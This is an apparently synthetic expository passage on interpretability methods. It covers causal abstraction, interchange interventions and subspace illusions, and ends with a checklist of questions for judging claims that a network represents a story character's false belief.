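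We can translate every state of the second circuit into a state of the first. B₁ equals D₁, and B₂ is 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. The translation is one-to-one, so it loses no information. The table shows how each circuit responds to changes when the shapes differ and the faces match.

| Circuit | What we do | Values of the two variables | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | nothing | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1 | 0 |
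| First | set B₁ to 1 | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1 | 1 |
| Second | nothing | D₁ = 0, D₂ = 0 | 0 |
| Second | set D₁ to 1 | D₁ = 1, D₂ = 0 | 0 |
| Second | set D₁ to 1 and make D₂ compare only the faces | D₁ = 1, D₂ = 1 | 1 |

The last row has the same effect as setting B₁ to 1 in the first circuit. The second circuit implements the first one's algorithm if we count this operation as an intervention, but not if interventions can only set variables to constants.

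A similar change would make almost any network seem to have a belief variable. Suppose a network records what Anna believes but never uses the record, and works out its answer directly from S, E and P. Setting the record to "drawer" doesn't change the answer. But if we also rewire the network so that the answer copies the record, it will answer "drawer", as the theory-theory model predicts. Few readers would accept this as evidence that the network had been using a belief. A single "swap" made through a flexible alignment map can hide the same kind of rewiring.

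### Why a trivial match explains little

Geiger and colleagues nevertheless accept a very permissive definition of implementation. A network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under some suitable translation of the network's variables. If every translation counts as suitable, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that networks implement nearly every algorithm. This resembles the collapse argument, in which a loose enough criterion for having a theory implies that anyone who simulates has one too.

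They reply that a true claim of implementation need not explain much. We usually want to predict what a network will do with other stories or after more training, as well as know how it handled the stories in one test. They imagine a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, and can also tell up from down, the child should manage the same task with arrows. A match that depends on an arbitrary lookup table gives no reason to expect this.

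Jing Huang and colleagues located variables in language models with linear maps and used those variables to predict how the models would handle new versions of a task. For instance, a model that can judge whether a price in dollars lies between two numbers might get the same question in Turkish lira. Models tended to answer correctly when they fitted the new input into the existing algorithm.

We could learn a subspace for Anna's belief on stories where she sees the marble, then use it on stories where someone phones her. If the network represents her belief correctly, it should answer correctly, and if it doesn't, we should be able to predict its wrong answer. The pointer-based model passes part of this test. Its algorithm carried over from CausalToM to BigToM, but the subspace for its state labels did not.

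This reply is somewhat imprecise because Geiger and colleagues do not say how far an algorithm has to generalise before it counts as an explanation. They expect the answer to depend on the system and on what researchers want to know.

### When a direction represents a belief

When we call some directions "Anna's belief", we also make a claim about what they represent. Geiger and colleagues use the same three conditions as Millière and Buckner, and we can apply those conditions to a candidate for B.

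The directions must carry information about what Anna believes, which a probe can test, and the network must use that information, which a swap can test. The directions must also be able to misrepresent her belief, which is different from Anna being wrong about the marble. If Anna watches Ben move the marble to the box, she believes it is in the box, so a network that represents her as believing it is in the basket is wrong about her belief.

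To test the last condition, we need stories that the network gets wrong. Suppose it answers "basket" although Anna watched the move, and we read out the directions. If we find "basket", and swapping in "box" from another story changes the answer to "box", the mistake had probably already occurred when the network represented her belief. If we find "box", the mistake came later. Researchers who keep only correctly answered stories, as Prakash and colleagues did in most of their experiments, cannot run this test.

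A theorist could also explain the mistake away. Suppose the network wrongly answers "basket" only when Anna watched the move and the story mentions the basket last. If we wrote this exception into F_B, the match would be perfect, and the network would then follow its rule correctly and never misrepresent anything. Geiger and colleagues suggest keeping the simpler rule because it may predict new cases better, and because a larger system may treat the exceptions as errors and correct them. In a language model, we could check whether further training on ordinary stories removes the exception.

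### What an IIA of 0.85 can mean

An IIA of 0.85 across swaps between all pairs of stories could mean that the match is slightly unreliable everywhere. It could also mean that the match is perfect for swaps among 92% of the stories and fails whenever a swap involves one of the others, since 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 0.85. The second case is more useful, because the failures may have a common cause.

Li and colleagues offer a way to tell these apart, which they used to find the hidden structure in their GPT-2 logic task. They draw a graph of the inputs and connect two inputs if swaps between them give the predicted result in both directions. They then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, by building up a group from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeping the largest.

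If each swap independently had an 85% chance of success, all 90 swaps among ten stories picked in advance would succeed less than one time in a million. But a search through thousands of stories would find some groups of ten where every swap succeeds by luck. So Li and colleagues also train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group, and check whether swaps among those inputs work.

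They applied this to Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, using lists of ten people who each fill a container with a drink. The hypothesis was that the network finds the answer by its place in the list. Only 24% of pairs were connected. The group where the hypothesis worked was mostly questions about the first three people and the last one, much as Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found by examining each position.

| How the classifier chose new inputs | IIA among them | Pairs connected |
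|---|---|---|
| By place in the list | 90% | 81% |
| By features inside the network | 98% | 97% |

The better score for internal features suggests that something besides place in the list affects whether the network uses order.

Their third case shows how a high score within a group can mislead. They looked for a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language spoken in a city, and its overall IIA was only 14.3%. The method found groups with an IIA of about 98%, but these consisted mainly of cities that share a language, English or Spanish. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another doesn't change the right answer, so a swap that does nothing also passes. The subspace mostly failed on swaps between cities with different languages, which are the ones that test whether it holds the language.

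The same could happen with a group of stories in which Anna always thinks the marble is in the basket, so researchers should score each group separately on swaps that ought to change the answer. They should also specify which stories belong in a group before testing on new ones. Otherwise, they could protect a theory from any failure by excluding the stories where it fails.

### Activations that no story produces

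An interchange intervention takes its values from a real run. But if we swap only some directions in a vector, the resulting mix of old and new values may never occur naturally. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a swap can change the answer through a pathway that is normally inactive.

Suppose one component has two values, u and w. In every story, u is 1 if Anna thinks the marble is in the basket and −1 if she thinks it is in the box, but u has no effect on later layers. The network would output "basket" if w were clearly positive and "box" if it were clearly negative, but w is always 0, so the answer comes from elsewhere in the network. A search for a direction that controls the answer can find the diagonal, which mixes u and w equally, so swapping along it changes both by the same amount.

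| Activation | u | w | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original story | 1 | 0 | basket |
| Counterfactual story | −1 | 0 | box |
| Original story, both values swapped | −1 | 0 | basket |
| Original story, diagonal swapped | 0 | −1 | box |

The diagonal swap uses the information in u to push w to a value that w never takes in any story, although the swap appears to transfer Anna's belief.

Makelov and colleagues found this in a language model on the task with Mary and John. Using DAS, they found a direction inside a multilayer perceptron that seemed to carry the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed very little. They argue that such directions are probably common inside multilayer perceptrons, because the next step discards many of the directions there. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem, and they found a direction there that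 further experiments confirmed was genuine. The labels that Prakash and colleagues found are also in the residual stream, so this explanation is less likely for them but still possible.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed the word "illusion". According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's group argued that the effect may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace, and that whether it is an illusion depends on how one defines a cause. Méloux and colleagues report that Wu's group still considers the directions useful for predicting and controlling the network.

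The example shows why the definition matters. Let s = u + w and d = u − w, so that w = (s − d)/2. If we describe the component with s and d, later layers respond to both, but their effects cancel in every normal run because s = d. Setting s alone changes the answer, so s is a cause by a simple interventionist standard. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many layers contain pairs of real variables that always cancel. Whether they are right may not matter to someone who only wants to change the network's answers, but it matters for a test of mindreading theories, because the question there is how the network normally works out what Anna believes.

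Several checks follow from the example:

- *Swap the whole component.* If this has no effect but swapping one direction inside it does, the direction is suspect.
- *Remove the part that later layers ignore.* Without u, the diagonal becomes w alone, and swapping w replaces 0 with 0. A genuine direction should keep its effect.
- *Compare the new activation with normal ones.* Here, w = −1 lies outside anything the network produces when it reads a story.

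Removing the direction from unaltered runs, as Steele and colleagues did with their routers, is a weaker check than it seems. Removing the diagonal from the original story's activation sets w to −0.5, which could also change the answer to "box".

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many common interventions create unnatural activations. Some are harmless because the change lies in directions that later layers ignore, but others trigger hidden pathways. The paper proposes an extra training term that keeps altered activations close to natural ones, but this has been tried only in simple settings and does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. The paper also suggests that a large enough set of test interventions will be adequate for many practical purposes.

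*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that swaps that succeed for the right reason are hard to tell from those that succeed for the wrong one, because nobody knows in advance which are which in a real network. The practice networks described earlier would help, because researchers could count how often a check flags a genuine belief variable or passes a false one.

### Questions to ask of a claimed match

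When someone claims that a network implements a theory of mindreading, a reader should ask:

1. Which rival theories predict a different answer for at least some of the swaps?
2. What is the score on swaps that should change the answer, leaving out those that should not?
3. What kind of alignment map did the researchers allow, and what does the same search score on a network with random weights?
4. Did the final test use names, containers and wordings that played no part in the search?
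5. How many other algorithms and places did they try, and did any do equally well?
6. Did they only swap values, or did the intervention also change the rules that connect them?
7. Does changing the supposed belief also change predictions of what the character will do, while leaving answers about reality alone?
8. Did they test how the network arrives at the belief, or only what it does with it?
9. On which stories does the match fail, and can one say in advance which new stories will fail?
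10. When the network gets a character's belief wrong, does the supposed belief variable hold the wrong value?
11. Do the altered activations resemble those in normal runs, and does the effect remain without the directions that later layers ignore?
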